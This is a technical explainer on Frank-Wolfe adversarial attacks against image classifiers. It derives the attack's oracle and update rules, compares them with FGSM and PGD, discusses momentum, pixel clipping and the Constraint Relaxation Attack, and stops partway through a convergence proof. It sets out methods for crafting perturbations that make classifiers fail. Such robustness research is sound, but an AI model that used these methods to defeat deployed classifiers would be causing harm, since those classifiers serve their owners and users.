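# Frank-Wolfe (conditional-gradient) adversarial attacks on image classifiers

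## What problem does an attack solve, and what does Frank-Wolfe replace?

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labels "gibbon" after each pixel value is changed by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the picture, and the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints it.

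An adversarial attack searches for such alterations. Researchers use attacks to measure how fragile a classifier is and to train sturdier ones. Many attacks treat the search as an optimization problem, looking for the most damaging change within a fixed set of allowed changes. The usual solver is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a step and, if the step leaves the allowed set, moves back to the nearest allowed point, which is called projection. Frank-Wolfe attacks use an older solver, from 1956, whose steps never leave the set, so they need no projection.

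Optimization researchers usually recommend Frank-Wolfe because projection can require a lot of computation. For the constraint set that most attack papers use, projection just clips each pixel value to an interval, which takes almost no computation. Frank-Wolfe therefore needs some other advantage there, such as taking fewer steps, producing smaller perturbations, or finding errors that PGD misses.

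### The attack as a minimization

Write the image x as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, d is 3,072. The attacker chooses a perturbation δ and shows the classifier x + δ. Bomze, Rinaldi and Zeffiro (2021), in *Frank-Wolfe and friends*, a survey of the method, give the problem in this form:

$$\min_{\delta \in S} f(x+\delta), \qquad S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

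S is the threat set and ε is its radius. The choice of f depends on the attacker's goal. In a targeted attack, the goal is one particular wrong label, and f is the training loss computed with that label, which is small when the classifier confidently predicts it. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, so f is minus the training loss on the correct label, and lowering f raises that loss. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, work with the targeted problem, which they describe as strictly harder.

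An attack succeeds when the label changes. The loss f is only a stand-in for that goal, and a badly behaved f can keep the attack from finding adversarial examples that exist. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows how this happens with cross-entropy, the usual training loss. When a classifier is nearly certain of the right label, the gradient of the loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. On one CIFAR-10 model, dividing the classifier's raw outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, was enough to make PGD effective again. A failed attack is therefore rather weak evidence that a model is robust.

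The norm determines what counts as a small change. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry in absolute value, so an ℓ∞ ball lets the attacker move every entry by up to ε independently. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) treats 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1 as the usual radii. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ radius allows every entry to move by 8 of the 255 brightness levels. If the change is spread evenly, the ℓ2 radius allows a little over 2 levels per entry and the ℓ1 radius allows about 1. The ℓ1 radius also allows twelve entries to move across the full brightness range if the rest stay unchanged, and ℓ1 perturbations tend to be closer to this sparse case.

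The sum x + δ must also be an image, with every entry between 0 and 1. Formulas often omit this constraint, which matters more for the algorithms than for the notation.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can access. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model and can compute the gradient of f by backpropagation, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. Chen and colleagues study a version in which the outputs are confidence scores for all classes rather than only the winning label. The attacker must then estimate the gradient from differences between scores, and attacks that do this are called zeroth-order attacks.

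### From one gradient step to PGD

The simplest white-box attack replaces f by its linear approximation at the original image,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \langle \delta, \nabla f(x)\rangle,$$

and minimizes that over the ℓ∞ ball. The entries of δ no longer interact, so each one should move as far as the ball allows, against the sign of its own gradient entry:

$$\delta = -\varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x)).$$

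This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, who write it with a plus sign because they maximize the training loss. They attribute its success to the high dimension of the input. If a linear model has d weights of average magnitude m, the FGSM perturbation shifts its output by εmd, which grows with the number of pixels while the largest change to any pixel stays at ε. FGSM is exactly optimal for logistic regression. When a logistic regression model had to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With the same ε, a neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed test images.

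For a deep network the linear approximation is good only near x, and a full step of size ε can overshoot. FGSM aims at speed and makes no claim to find the best perturbation, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out. The natural repair is to take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Some of these steps will leave S, and so a projection has to follow each one. In the optimization literature, PGD with step size η is

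$$\delta_{t+1} = P_S\big(\delta_t - \eta \,\nabla f(x+\delta_t)\big),$$

where P_S denotes projection onto S. The attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard is slightly different:

$$\delta_{t+1} = P_S\big(\delta_t - \eta \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x+\delta_t))\big).$$

Both rules are called PGD. Under the exact-gradient rule, a pixel whose gradient entry is a hundred times smaller moves a hundred times less, and the whole step can be tiny when the classifier is confident. Under the sign rule, every pixel with a nonzero gradient entry moves by the full η. Chen and colleagues note in a footnote that the sign rule is steepest descent in the ℓ∞ norm. Among all steps whose largest entry has magnitude η, it takes the one that lowers the linear approximation most, so each step solves the FGSM problem in a small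 ball around the current point. A theorem about exact-gradient PGD therefore does not automatically cover the sign-step attack that people run, and an experiment in which a method beats exact-gradient PGD is not evidence that it beats the sign-step version. From here on, PGD for ℓ∞ means the sign-step version.

### What projection costs

Projecting a point onto a set S means finding the point of S closest to it in Euclidean distance, which is itself a small optimization problem. Solving it can be slow for an arbitrary convex set, but there are shortcuts for the three norm balls.

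Projecting a perturbation onto an ℓ∞ ball only requires clipping each entry. With a radius of 8/255, an entry of 10/255 becomes 8/255, and entries already within the limits don't change. The same clip can also keep pixels between 0 and 1, because the two allowed ranges for each pixel overlap in a single interval.

For ℓ2, the projection multiplies every entry of δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if δ is longer than ε. This takes one pass over the entries to compute the length and another to shrink them.

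Finding the nearest point in the ℓ1 ball is more complicated. One subtracts the same amount θ from the magnitude of every entry and sets to zero any that would go negative, choosing θ so that the remaining magnitudes sum to ε. For example, with the vector (5, 3, 1) and a radius of 4, subtracting θ = 2 gives (3, 1, 0), which sums to 4. The hard part is finding θ, because it depends on which entries stay nonzero. *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions* (Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, 2008) gives two methods. The first sorts the entries and takes time of order d log d. The second replaces the sort with a search similar to median-finding and takes expected time of order d.

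For ℓ1 attacks, the pixel range does complicate the projection. Earlier ℓ1 versions of PGD projected onto the ball and then clipped to the pixel range, which gives an allowed point but generally not the nearest one. Croce and Hein prove that an attack using this shortcut cannot reach part of the threat set. They derive the exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the pixel range, which also takes time of order d log d, and it gave stronger attacks in almost all of their comparisons.

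Even sorting the 3,072 numbers adds little computation to an attack step, which already needs a forward and a backward pass through a network that may have millions of weights.

### The Frank-Wolfe step

Marguerite Straus-Frank and Philip Wolfe published their method in 1956 for convex quadratic functions over polytopes. Researchers later extended it to other smooth functions, and it is also called the conditional gradient method. Jaggi (2013), in *Revisiting Frank-Wolfe*, gave it stronger convergence results and connected it to a range of sparse problems, which helped revive it in machine learning. One iteration on the attack problem goes as follows.

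1. Compute the gradient g_t of f at x + δ_t, and with it the linear approximation of f at that point.
2. Find the point v_t of the threat set that minimizes the inner product ⟨v, g_t⟩. The routine that returns v_t is the linear minimization oracle (LMO).
3. Average: δ_{t+1} = (1 − γ_t) δ_t + γ_t v_t, with a step size γ_t between 0 and 1.

A linear function reaches its minimum over a ball on the boundary, so v_t lies on the boundary of S even when the minimum of f is close to the current point. Averaging the current point with v_t moves it only part of the way to v_t.

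It also keeps the iterate feasible. S is convex, which means that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it, and δ_{t+1} lies on the segment from δ_t to v_t. For a norm ball the triangle inequality gives the same result in one line:

$$\|(1-\gamma_t)\delta_t + \gamma_t v_t\| \le (1-\gamma_t)\varepsilon + \gamma_t\varepsilon = \varepsilon.$$

The argument requires a starting point inside S, such as δ = 0. It does not depend on any property of f, so it holds for a neural network's loss as well as for a convex function.

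Suppose a pixel entry has already moved by +6 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels, and its gradient favours a further increase. PGD with a step of 4 moves the entry to +10, then clips it to +8. Frank-Wolfe with γ = 1/4 moves it a quarter of the way from +6 to +8, which is +6.5. Both methods use the sign of the same gradient entry. *Adaptive Conditional Gradient Descent* (Khademi and Silveti-Falls, 2025) treats the conditional gradient method and normalized steepest descent as one template with one oracle. Steepest descent adds the oracle's output to the current point, whereas Frank-Wolfe moves the current point toward that output. In the ℓ∞ case, Frank-Wolfe therefore replaces an addition and a clip with a weighted average. Chen and colleagues also add momentum, a running average of past gradients.

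If the oracle minimizes over the norm ball alone, x + v_t may contain pixel values below 0 or above 1, and so may the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in another footnote that image attacks still need a clip to the pixel range after each iteration, so their attack is projection-free only with respect to the norm ball.

In *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets*, Combettes and Pokutta (2021) compare how much computation the two operations need on different sets. They find that linear minimization has "no significant advantage" for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls, since both operations have closed forms, but that it saves more computation for the ℓ1 ball and for sets of low-rank matrices. Woodstock (2025), in *High-precision linear minimization is no slower than projection*, proves that for any compact convex set, one projection and one scaling of a vector are enough to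 solve the linear problem to high precision. These results compare computation per step, and Combettes and Pokutta caution that a method that projects may need fewer steps.

For ℓ∞, Chen and colleagues therefore base their case for Frank-Wolfe on perturbation size rather than projection time. They say that PGD tends to finish on or near the boundary of the threat set, so its perturbations are large, while Frank-Wolfe's averaging pulls each iterate back toward the original image.

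### Robust models and how to measure them

The attack problem also sits inside a method of defence. Adversarial training chooses the weights θ of a classifier by solving

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where L is the training loss and y the correct label. The inner maximization is the untargeted attack. In practice each training step runs an attack on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed versions, so every gradient that the attack uses adds to the bill for training. A robust model is a classifier that resists perturbations in some threat set, usually thanks to training of this kind. The resistance is partial: the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

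"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" conjectures that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input is unlikely to find much better maxima than PGD does. For a handful of images, the paper reports restarting PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball. The runs ended at many different perturbations but at very similar loss values. Frank-Wolfe also uses only these gradients, so if the conjecture is right, it may reach a good perturbation sooner, or reach a smaller one, but it should not expose many errors on robust models that a well-run PGD attack misses.

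Croce and Hein trace many inflated claims of robustness to PGD run with a poorly chosen fixed step size or an unsuitable loss. Their remedy is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss unaffected by the scale of the model's outputs. The others are FAB, which is also a white-box attack, and Square Attack, which only queries the model. None of the four is a Frank-Wolfe method. AutoAttack reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which none of the attacks finds an adversarial example. On 13 of the more than 50 models Croce and Hein tested, robust accuracy was more than 10% lower than the original paper reported.

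Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, because another attack might succeed where these four failed. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), each entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, lists the AutoAttack result beside the best known accuracy. The measure also gives no credit for a small perturbation, since an adversarial example in the middle of the threat set counts as much as one on its edge.

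## How does the white-box attack work, step by step?

The Frank-Wolfe step does not specify where the search starts, which vector goes into the LMO, how far each step moves, or what happens to pixel values that leave the range from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues first posted their attack in November 2018, and a revised version with momentum appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020.

### The algorithm

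In the 2020 version, the attacker picks a radius ε, a step size γ, a momentum parameter β between 0 and 1, and a number of steps T. The search starts at the original image, so δ_0 = 0. The running average of gradients starts at the first gradient. Each step t has four parts.

1. Compute the gradient g_t = ∇f(x + δ_t) by backpropagation.
2. Update the running average: m_t = β m_{t−1} + (1 − β) g_t.
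3. Call the LMO on m_t, which returns v_t.
4. Move part of the way to that point: δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ_t (v_t − δ_t).

Only the second part differs from the ordinary Frank-Wolfe method, and setting β = 0 removes the difference, because m_t then equals g_t.

### What the oracle returns

The LMO has to find the v with ‖v‖_p ≤ ε that makes ⟨v, m⟩ as small as possible. Chen and colleagues solve this with Hölder's inequality, which bounds an inner product by a product of two norms:

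$$|\langle v, m\rangle| \le \|v\|_p \,\|m\|_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

Since ‖v‖_p is at most ε, the inner product cannot fall below −ε‖m‖_q. It remains to find a v that reaches this bound. Hölder's inequality becomes an equality when |v_i|^p is proportional to |m_i|^q, which means |v_i| = c|m_i|^{q/p} for some constant c. Giving each v_i the opposite sign to m_i makes the inner product negative, and choosing c so that v has norm exactly ε gives

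$$v_i = -\varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(m_i)\left(\frac{|m_i|}{\|m\|_q}\right)^{q/p}.$$

Substituting this v into the inner product gives −ε‖m‖_q, so no other point of the ball does better.

For p = 2, q is also 2 and the exponent is 1, so v points in the opposite direction to m and has length ε. As p grows toward infinity, q approaches 1 and the exponent approaches 0, so wherever m has a nonzero entry, the magnitude of the matching entry of v approaches ε, regardless of the size of m's entry.

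The formula does not work at p = 1, where q is infinite. Hölder's inequality still holds, with ‖m‖_∞, the largest magnitude in m, as the second norm. Putting the whole budget ε on the entry with that magnitude reaches the bound. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) list this case separately in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*. They use Frank-Wolfe attacks to train robust models, and their algorithm has no momentum.

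The vector m = (3, −4) with ε = 1 shows how different the three answers are:

| Threat set | Oracle's answer | Answer for (3, −4) | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball | ±ε in the entry where m is largest in magnitude, 0 elsewhere | (0, 1) | −4 |
| ℓ2 ball | −ε m / ‖m‖₂ | (−0.6, 0.8) | −5 |
| ℓ∞ ball | −ε sign(m) | (−1, 1) | −7 |

An ℓ∞ step pushes every pixel value. An ℓ1 step pushes only one and shrinks the perturbation everywhere else, so after K steps from the original image, at most K values have changed.

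In all three cases, multiplying m by a positive number leaves the LMO's output unchanged, so a very small gradient does not shorten the step. Chen and colleagues say in a footnote that they did not use exact-gradient PGD as a baseline because it needs a large step size to move away from the original image, but the large steps then take it outside the ball, where projection almost stops its progress. The LMO avoids this problem, as does the sign step in the usual ℓ∞ form of PGD.

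### FGSM, and what repeated steps add

With one iteration (T = 1) and a full step (γ = 1), the attack reduces to FGSM. The running average m_0 is the gradient at the original image, and the step ends at the oracle's output, which shifts that image by −ε sign(∇f(x)).

When the attack uses more steps and a smaller γ, substituting the ℓ∞ solution into the fourth part of the algorithm gives the first line below. The second line is PGD with step size η.

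$$\text{Frank-Wolfe:}\quad \delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \gamma\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(m_t) - \gamma\,\delta_t$$

$$\text{PGD:}\quad \delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_t - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

Apart from momentum, the Frank-Wolfe update contains the same sign step as PGD, with η = γε. It also contains a term that PGD lacks, −γδ_t, which moves every pixel value back toward the original image by a fraction γ of its current distance from that image.

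Frank-Wolfe's step length depends on how far a pixel value has already moved. Suppose it has moved by a from its original value. If the next step is in the same direction, Frank-Wolfe moves it by another γ(ε − a), which approaches zero near the boundary. If the gradient reverses, Frank-Wolfe moves it back by γ(ε + a), which can be almost twice the size of the first step. PGD moves it by η in either direction until it reaches the limit. If the gradient entry for a pixel value is exactly zero, PGD leaves the value where it is, while Frank-Wolfe shrinks its perturbation toward zero. This assumes that the code uses the common convention sign(0) = 0 and that the running average is also zero.

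Chen and colleagues chose γ by searching from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They settled on 0.5 for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, where ε was 0.3. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they chose 0.1, with ε at 0.05. The first Frank-Wolfe step therefore moves a pixel value by 0.15 on MNIST and by 0.005 on ImageNet. Their search for PGD step sizes gave 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for ImageNet.

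On ImageNet, two PGD steps in the same direction can reach the edge of the ball, while the first Frank-Wolfe step covers a tenth of the distance. The smallest PGD step size tested on ImageNet was 0.01, still twice the size of the first Frank-Wolfe step. If Frank-Wolfe ends with smaller perturbations on ImageNet, its smaller steps could account for part of the difference, whatever the pull contributes.

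### Momentum

Writing out the running average shows how much each gradient counts:

$$m_t = \beta^t g_0 + (1-\beta)\sum_{s=1}^{t}\beta^{t-s} g_s.$$

Averaging damps changes of direction from one step to the next. Chen and colleagues tried β at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, and chose 0.9 on both datasets. With β at 0.9, m in the second step is 90% the first gradient and 10% the new one, so the sign for a pixel value flips only if its new gradient entry has the opposite sign and is more than nine times as large. In the fifth step, the first gradient still has a weight of about 0.66. Their attacks needed about three steps on MNIST and five on ImageNet on average, so most runs ended before the later gradients had much influence.

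In the extreme case where no later gradient outweighs the first, all the signs stay the same and

$$\delta_t = -\varepsilon\,\big(1-(1-\gamma)^t\big)\,\mathrm{sign}(g_0).$$

This is a scaled-down FGSM perturbation. The attack moves in a straight line from the original image toward the FGSM point. Real runs depart from this line wherever a sign flips, but with β = 0.9 and only a few steps, they probably stay fairly close to it.

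Momentum also works without Frank-Wolfe. Chen and colleagues used MI-FGSM, a 2018 attack that adds momentum to the sign-step method, as a baseline, and they also chose β = 0.9 for it by search. Their own attack differs from PGD in both momentum and the Frank-Wolfe step, so MI-FGSM is the better baseline for judging the Frank-Wolfe step alone.

### The perturbation as a weighted sum

Because each step is an average, δ after several steps is an average of all the oracle's answers so far, possibly with some weight left on the starting point. Two steps are enough to see the pattern:

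$$\delta_2 = (1-\gamma_1)(1-\gamma_0)\,\delta_0 + (1-\gamma_1)\gamma_0\, v_0 + \gamma_1 v_1.$$

Each further step multiplies all the existing terms by 1 − γ and adds one new term. After K steps,

$$\delta_K = \delta_0\prod_{l=0}^{K-1}(1-\gamma_l) + \sum_{l=0}^{K-1}\alpha_l v_l, \qquad \alpha_l = \gamma_l\prod_{i=l+1}^{K-1}(1-\gamma_i).$$

Proposition 1 of Tsiligkaridis and Roberts is this identity without the δ_0 term and with weights α_l that sum to one. Their proof uses the schedule γ_k = c/(c+k), so γ_0 = 1 and the factor 1 − γ_0 removes the starting point from the sum. A random starting perturbation would still affect the attack, but only through the gradient at that starting point.

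The choice c = 2 gives the schedule γ_k = 2/(k+2), a standard one for Frank-Wolfe. Here 1 − γ_i = i/(i+2), and most of the product cancels:

$$\alpha_l = \frac{2}{l+2}\cdot\frac{(l+1)(l+2)}{K(K+1)} = \frac{2(l+1)}{K(K+1)}.$$

These weights are proportional to 1, 2, …, K and sum to one because 1 + 2 + … + K equals K(K+1)/2. After ten steps, the first answer has weight 1/55 and the last has 10/55. A larger c shifts more weight to recent answers, and c = 1 gives every answer the same weight, 1/K. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts recommend c above 1. They note that the attacker could also search for the best step size at each iteration, though this takes extra computation.

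With a constant γ, as in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the weights are γ(1−γ)^{K−1−l} and sum to

$$\sum_{l=0}^{K-1}\alpha_l = 1-(1-\gamma)^K.$$

The remaining weight, (1−γ)^K, stays on the original image. Proposition 1 therefore requires a first step of 1, so as stated it does not cover this schedule.

A small example with two pixel values and ε = 1 shows how Frank-Wolfe and PGD differ. The oracle returns (1, 1) in the first step and (1, −1) in the second and third. PGD uses the same signs and takes steps of 0.5. In a real attack, the two methods would reach different points and compute different gradients, but the example keeps the signs the same to compare only the update rules.

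| After step | Oracle's signs | Frank-Wolfe, γ_k = 2/(k+2) | Frank-Wolfe, γ = 0.5 | PGD, step 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+, +) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (+, −) | (1, −1/3) | (0.75, −0.25) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (+, −) | (1, −2/3) | (0.875, −0.625) | (1, −0.5) |

The decreasing schedule jumps to a corner of the ball in the first step, then corrects the second value with steps of 2/3 and 1/2. After three steps the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the second value is 1/6 − 1/3 − 1/2 = −2/3, as in the last row. One more step with the same signs would take PGD to (1, −1), with no trace of the early push in the wrong direction. Frank-Wolfe with the decreasing schedule would reach (1, −0.8). Its second value would get closer to −1 with every further step but never reach it, because the first answer always keeps some weight.

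The first value shows what a constant γ does. All three answers agree on it, and yet with γ = 0.5 it only gets to 0.875. In general, when the search starts at the original image, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\delta_K\|_p \le \varepsilon\big(1-(1-\gamma)^K\big).$$

This ceiling depends on the step size and the number of steps, not on the classifier. With the ImageNet settings, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, five steps can produce a perturbation of at most about 0.0205. Chen and colleagues report an average of 0.019 for attacks that took 4.8 steps on average. That is close to the ceiling, so the perturbations on ImageNet are small largely because the steps are small and the attack finishes early.

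A schedule that begins with a full step can produce a perturbation with the maximum ℓ∞ size, ε. A pixel value stays at that limit if the sign of its gradient never changes, and one such value is enough to give the whole perturbation size ε. An image with thousands of pixel values will usually have one. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran 20-step Frank-Wolfe attacks on standard and robust CIFAR-10 networks, and the perturbations were nearly maximal in the ℓ∞ norm in both cases. Using Frank-Wolfe is therefore not enough to keep ℓ∞ perturbations small, and the attacker also has to choose small steps and stop as soon as the label changes.

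### Keeping pixel values between 0 and 1

None of these formulas includes the pixel range, so Chen and colleagues clip the image to that range after each step. The perturbation stays in the ball because the original image lies inside the range, and clipping can therefore only move a pixel value closer to its original value.

The ℓ∞ ball also permits a cleaner solution. For each pixel value x_i, the two constraints together confine δ_i to one interval, with end points

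$$a_i = \max(-\varepsilon, -x_i), \qquad b_i = \min(\varepsilon, 1-x_i).$$

The inner product ⟨v, m⟩ is a sum with one term per pixel value, so the LMO can minimize each term separately. It returns the lower limit a_i where m_i is positive and the upper limit b_i where m_i is negative. This takes no more computation than the sign formula. Averages of these outputs stay inside all the intervals, so the attack never has to clip.

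The two solutions produce different attacks. Suppose a nearly white ImageNet pixel has a value of 0.98, again with ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, and the gradient always leads the attack to brighten it. The value can rise by only 0.02 before reaching pure white. The ordinary oracle returns a target perturbation of 0.05 at each step, so the perturbation grows through 0.005, 0.0095, 0.0136 and 0.0172. The fifth step would take it past 0.02, so clipping holds it there. The oracle for the combined constraint returns a target of 0.02 from the start. After five steps the value has risen by only 0.0082, and with these step sizes it never reaches pure white.

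The ordinary and combined oracles also give different results when the running average changes sign. Most of an MNIST image is pure black background, where a pixel value can only increase. Suppose the first step, with γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, raises a background value from 0 to 0.15, and the running average then changes sign. The ordinary oracle returns −0.3, so the next step averages 0.15 and −0.3 to get −0.075, which is clipped to 0. The combined oracle returns 0, so the value falls only to 0.075.

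Clipping thus lets the attack move faster wherever a pixel value is close to black or white, which may well help when the attack has only a few steps. The drawback is theoretical. A clipped point no longer lies on the segment between the old perturbation and the oracle's output, so the weighted-sum identity fails for the clipped values, and a convergence proof that assumes a plain Frank-Wolfe step does not cover the clipped attack. With the combined oracle, the identity still holds and the proof still applies. The pseudocode of Tsiligkaridis and Roberts has no step that keeps pixel values in range, so anyone implementing it for images has to choose between clipping and the combined oracle.

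Other norms need more work because the ball constrains the pixel values jointly. For ℓ2, the combined oracle returns −s·m with every entry clipped to its pixel limits. It searches for the scale s at which the result has length ε. If the pixel range is too narrow to reach that length, it sets every entry to its limit. The ℓ1 ball needs a different routine.

### Aiming outside the ball

The November 2018 version of the attack had no momentum. Instead, it called the LMO over an enlarged ball of radius λε, with λ ≥ 1, and if λ was greater than 1, it projected the new point back onto the original ball. Chen and colleagues argued that this made the method more general and improved the attack. They reported the highest success rates among the attacks they compared on two ImageNet classifiers, although their convergence theorem covered only λ = 1. The 2020 version replaced λ with momentum. A public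 notebook, *Frank-Wolfe variant for adversarial attacks on Inception V3 model*, implements both designs for one of those classifiers.

For the ℓ∞ ball, the 2018 update is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big((1-\gamma)\,\delta_t - \gamma\lambda\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big).$$

The pull toward the original image is as strong as before, but the sign step is λ times larger. In the earlier example, where a pixel value has moved by +6 under a budget of 8 and γ = 1/4, ordinary Frank-Wolfe takes it to +6.5. With λ = 2, the oracle returns +16, the average is +8.5, and clipping brings it back to +8. If λ grows while the product γλε stays fixed at some η, γ shrinks to zero, the pull disappears, and the update becomes PGD with step size η. So λ controls where the attack falls between Frank-Wolfe and PGD. Any λ above 1 brings projection back and lets pixel values reach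 the boundary after finitely many steps, which weakens the argument that the attack produces smaller perturbations.

*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Constraint Relaxation Attack, which is built on PGD and also steps outside the ball, but in a different way. It first runs PGD to find the wrong labels the classifier is most likely to give, then targets the top candidates one at a time with sign steps. The step size α starts at ε/2 and halves every 30 iterations, for up to 150 iterations. For the first ten iterations of each 30-iteration block, the attack clips to a ball of radius ε + α, which for ε = 8/255 is 12/255 in the first block, 10/255 in the second and 9/255 in the third. It then returns to radius ε, except for one iteration two-thirds of the way through the block, when it shrinks the radius to ε − α as a partial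 restart. After every iteration, the attack also clips a copy of the current point to radius ε and checks whether the classifier gets that copy wrong, so any example it returns is within radius ε.

The 2018 Frank-Wolfe attack projects back onto the threat set before it computes the next gradient, so it never computes gradients outside that set. Its larger ball only makes the steps longer. The Constraint Relaxation Attack computes gradients outside the threat set for several iterations in a row. Its inventors expect this to help the search escape local optima, and they suggest that models trained to resist perturbations up to ε may be weaker just beyond it. Good results for their attack are therefore not evidence for choosing λ above 1 in the Frank-Wolfe attack.

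Pan and colleagues compared their attack with AutoAttack on 105 robust models from RobustBench. Their attack gave the lower robust accuracy on 95 of them, with about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. On one CIFAR-10 model, it fooled the model on 18 images where AutoAttack had failed. They reran AutoAttack on those images with 100 different random seeds, and it still failed every time on ten of them.

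Removing the enlarged ball and leaving everything else unchanged raised the measured robust accuracy of six leading models by between 0.12 and 0.27 percentage points. The effect is small, but it changes the result of the comparison with AutoAttack, because without the enlarged ball the attack was no stronger than AutoAttack on any of the six.

The test measured only accuracy, so it cannot show that relaxation causes the speed-up. Much of the speed-up comes simply from leaving out Square Attack, AutoAttack's query-only component. On the model with the 18 extra images, AutoAttack averaged 5,344 forward passes per image, and Square Attack accounted for most of them. When Pan and colleagues added relaxation to AutoAttack's version of PGD, robust accuracy fell by only 0.03 and 0.05 points on two models. They conclude that the benefit depends on the underlying attack. None of these tests used a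 Frank-Wolfe step, so it is still unknown whether gradients from outside the ball would help one.

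## What do the convergence guarantees promise?

Averaging keeps every iterate inside the threat set but does not guarantee that the attack progresses. Chen and colleagues prove a limited guarantee. If the loss f is smooth and the step size suits it, after enough steps at least one iterate is close to a stationary point, where no small move within the threat set lowers f to first order.

### The Frank-Wolfe gap

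The theorem measures closeness to stationarity with the Frank-Wolfe gap, the largest decrease that the linear approximation of f predicts over the threat set:

$$G(\delta) = \max_{v\in S}\,\langle \delta - v,\ \nabla f(x+\delta)\rangle.$$

The gap G(δ) is never negative, because v = δ is one of the choices and gives zero. It is zero exactly when δ is stationary. If G(δ) is positive, some v in S has ⟨v − δ, ∇f⟩ < 0, and a short enough move from δ toward v stays in S and lowers f. If G(δ) is zero, no such v exists. The length of the gradient would not work as a measure of stationarity, because the best perturbation often lies on the boundary of the ball, where the gradient can still be large.

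For the ℓ∞ ball, the smallest value of ⟨v, ∇f⟩ is −ε‖∇f‖₁, which gives

$$G(\delta) = \varepsilon\|\nabla f\|_1 + \langle\delta,\nabla f\rangle.$$

Each pixel value contributes to the gap the magnitude of its gradient entry times its distance from the limit that would lower f. Take ε = 1, δ = (0.5, −0.25) and a gradient of (3, −4). The first value should fall to −1, a distance of 1.5, so it contributes 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The second should rise to 1, a distance of 1.25, so it contributes 4 × 1.25 = 5. The gap is 9.5, matching the formula's 7 + 1.5 + 1. It reaches zero only when every pixel value either has a zero gradient entry or is already at the limit that would lower f.

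Khademi and Silveti-Falls point out that computing the gap takes almost no extra work, since the ordinary method already has the gradient and the oracle's output. With momentum, the method passes the oracle a running average of gradients instead of the current gradient, so the attacker needs a second oracle call to compute the gap. For an ℓ∞ constraint, that call only requires summing the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

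If f were convex, the gap would also bound how far the current loss is above the lowest loss in the ball. A convex function never falls below its linear approximation, so no perturbation in the ball could lower the loss by more than G(δ). A neural network's loss is not convex in the image, so a small gap does not rule out a much better perturbation elsewhere in the ball.

### The theorem and its proof

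The proof needs two constants. The first is the Euclidean diameter D of the threat set, the largest distance between any two of its points. The second is a smoothness constant L, which limits how fast the gradient can change:

$$\|\nabla f(y)-\nabla f(z)\|_2 \le L\,\|y-z\|_2.$$

This condition implies that f never rises above its linear approximation by more than L/2 times the squared distance. Chen and colleagues state only this weaker bound as their assumption, but they use the condition on the gradient itself in their argument about momentum.

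Write f_t, g_t and G_t for the loss, gradient and gap after t steps, and h for the initial excess loss, the difference between the loss at the original image and the lowest loss in the threat set. A step covers a distance of at most γD, so smoothness gives

$$f_{t+1} \le f_t + \gamma\langle g_t, v_t-\delta_t\rangle + \tfrac12 LD^2\gamma^2.$$

Without momentum, the inner product equals −G_t. Each step then lowers the loss by γG_t, apart from an error of order γ².

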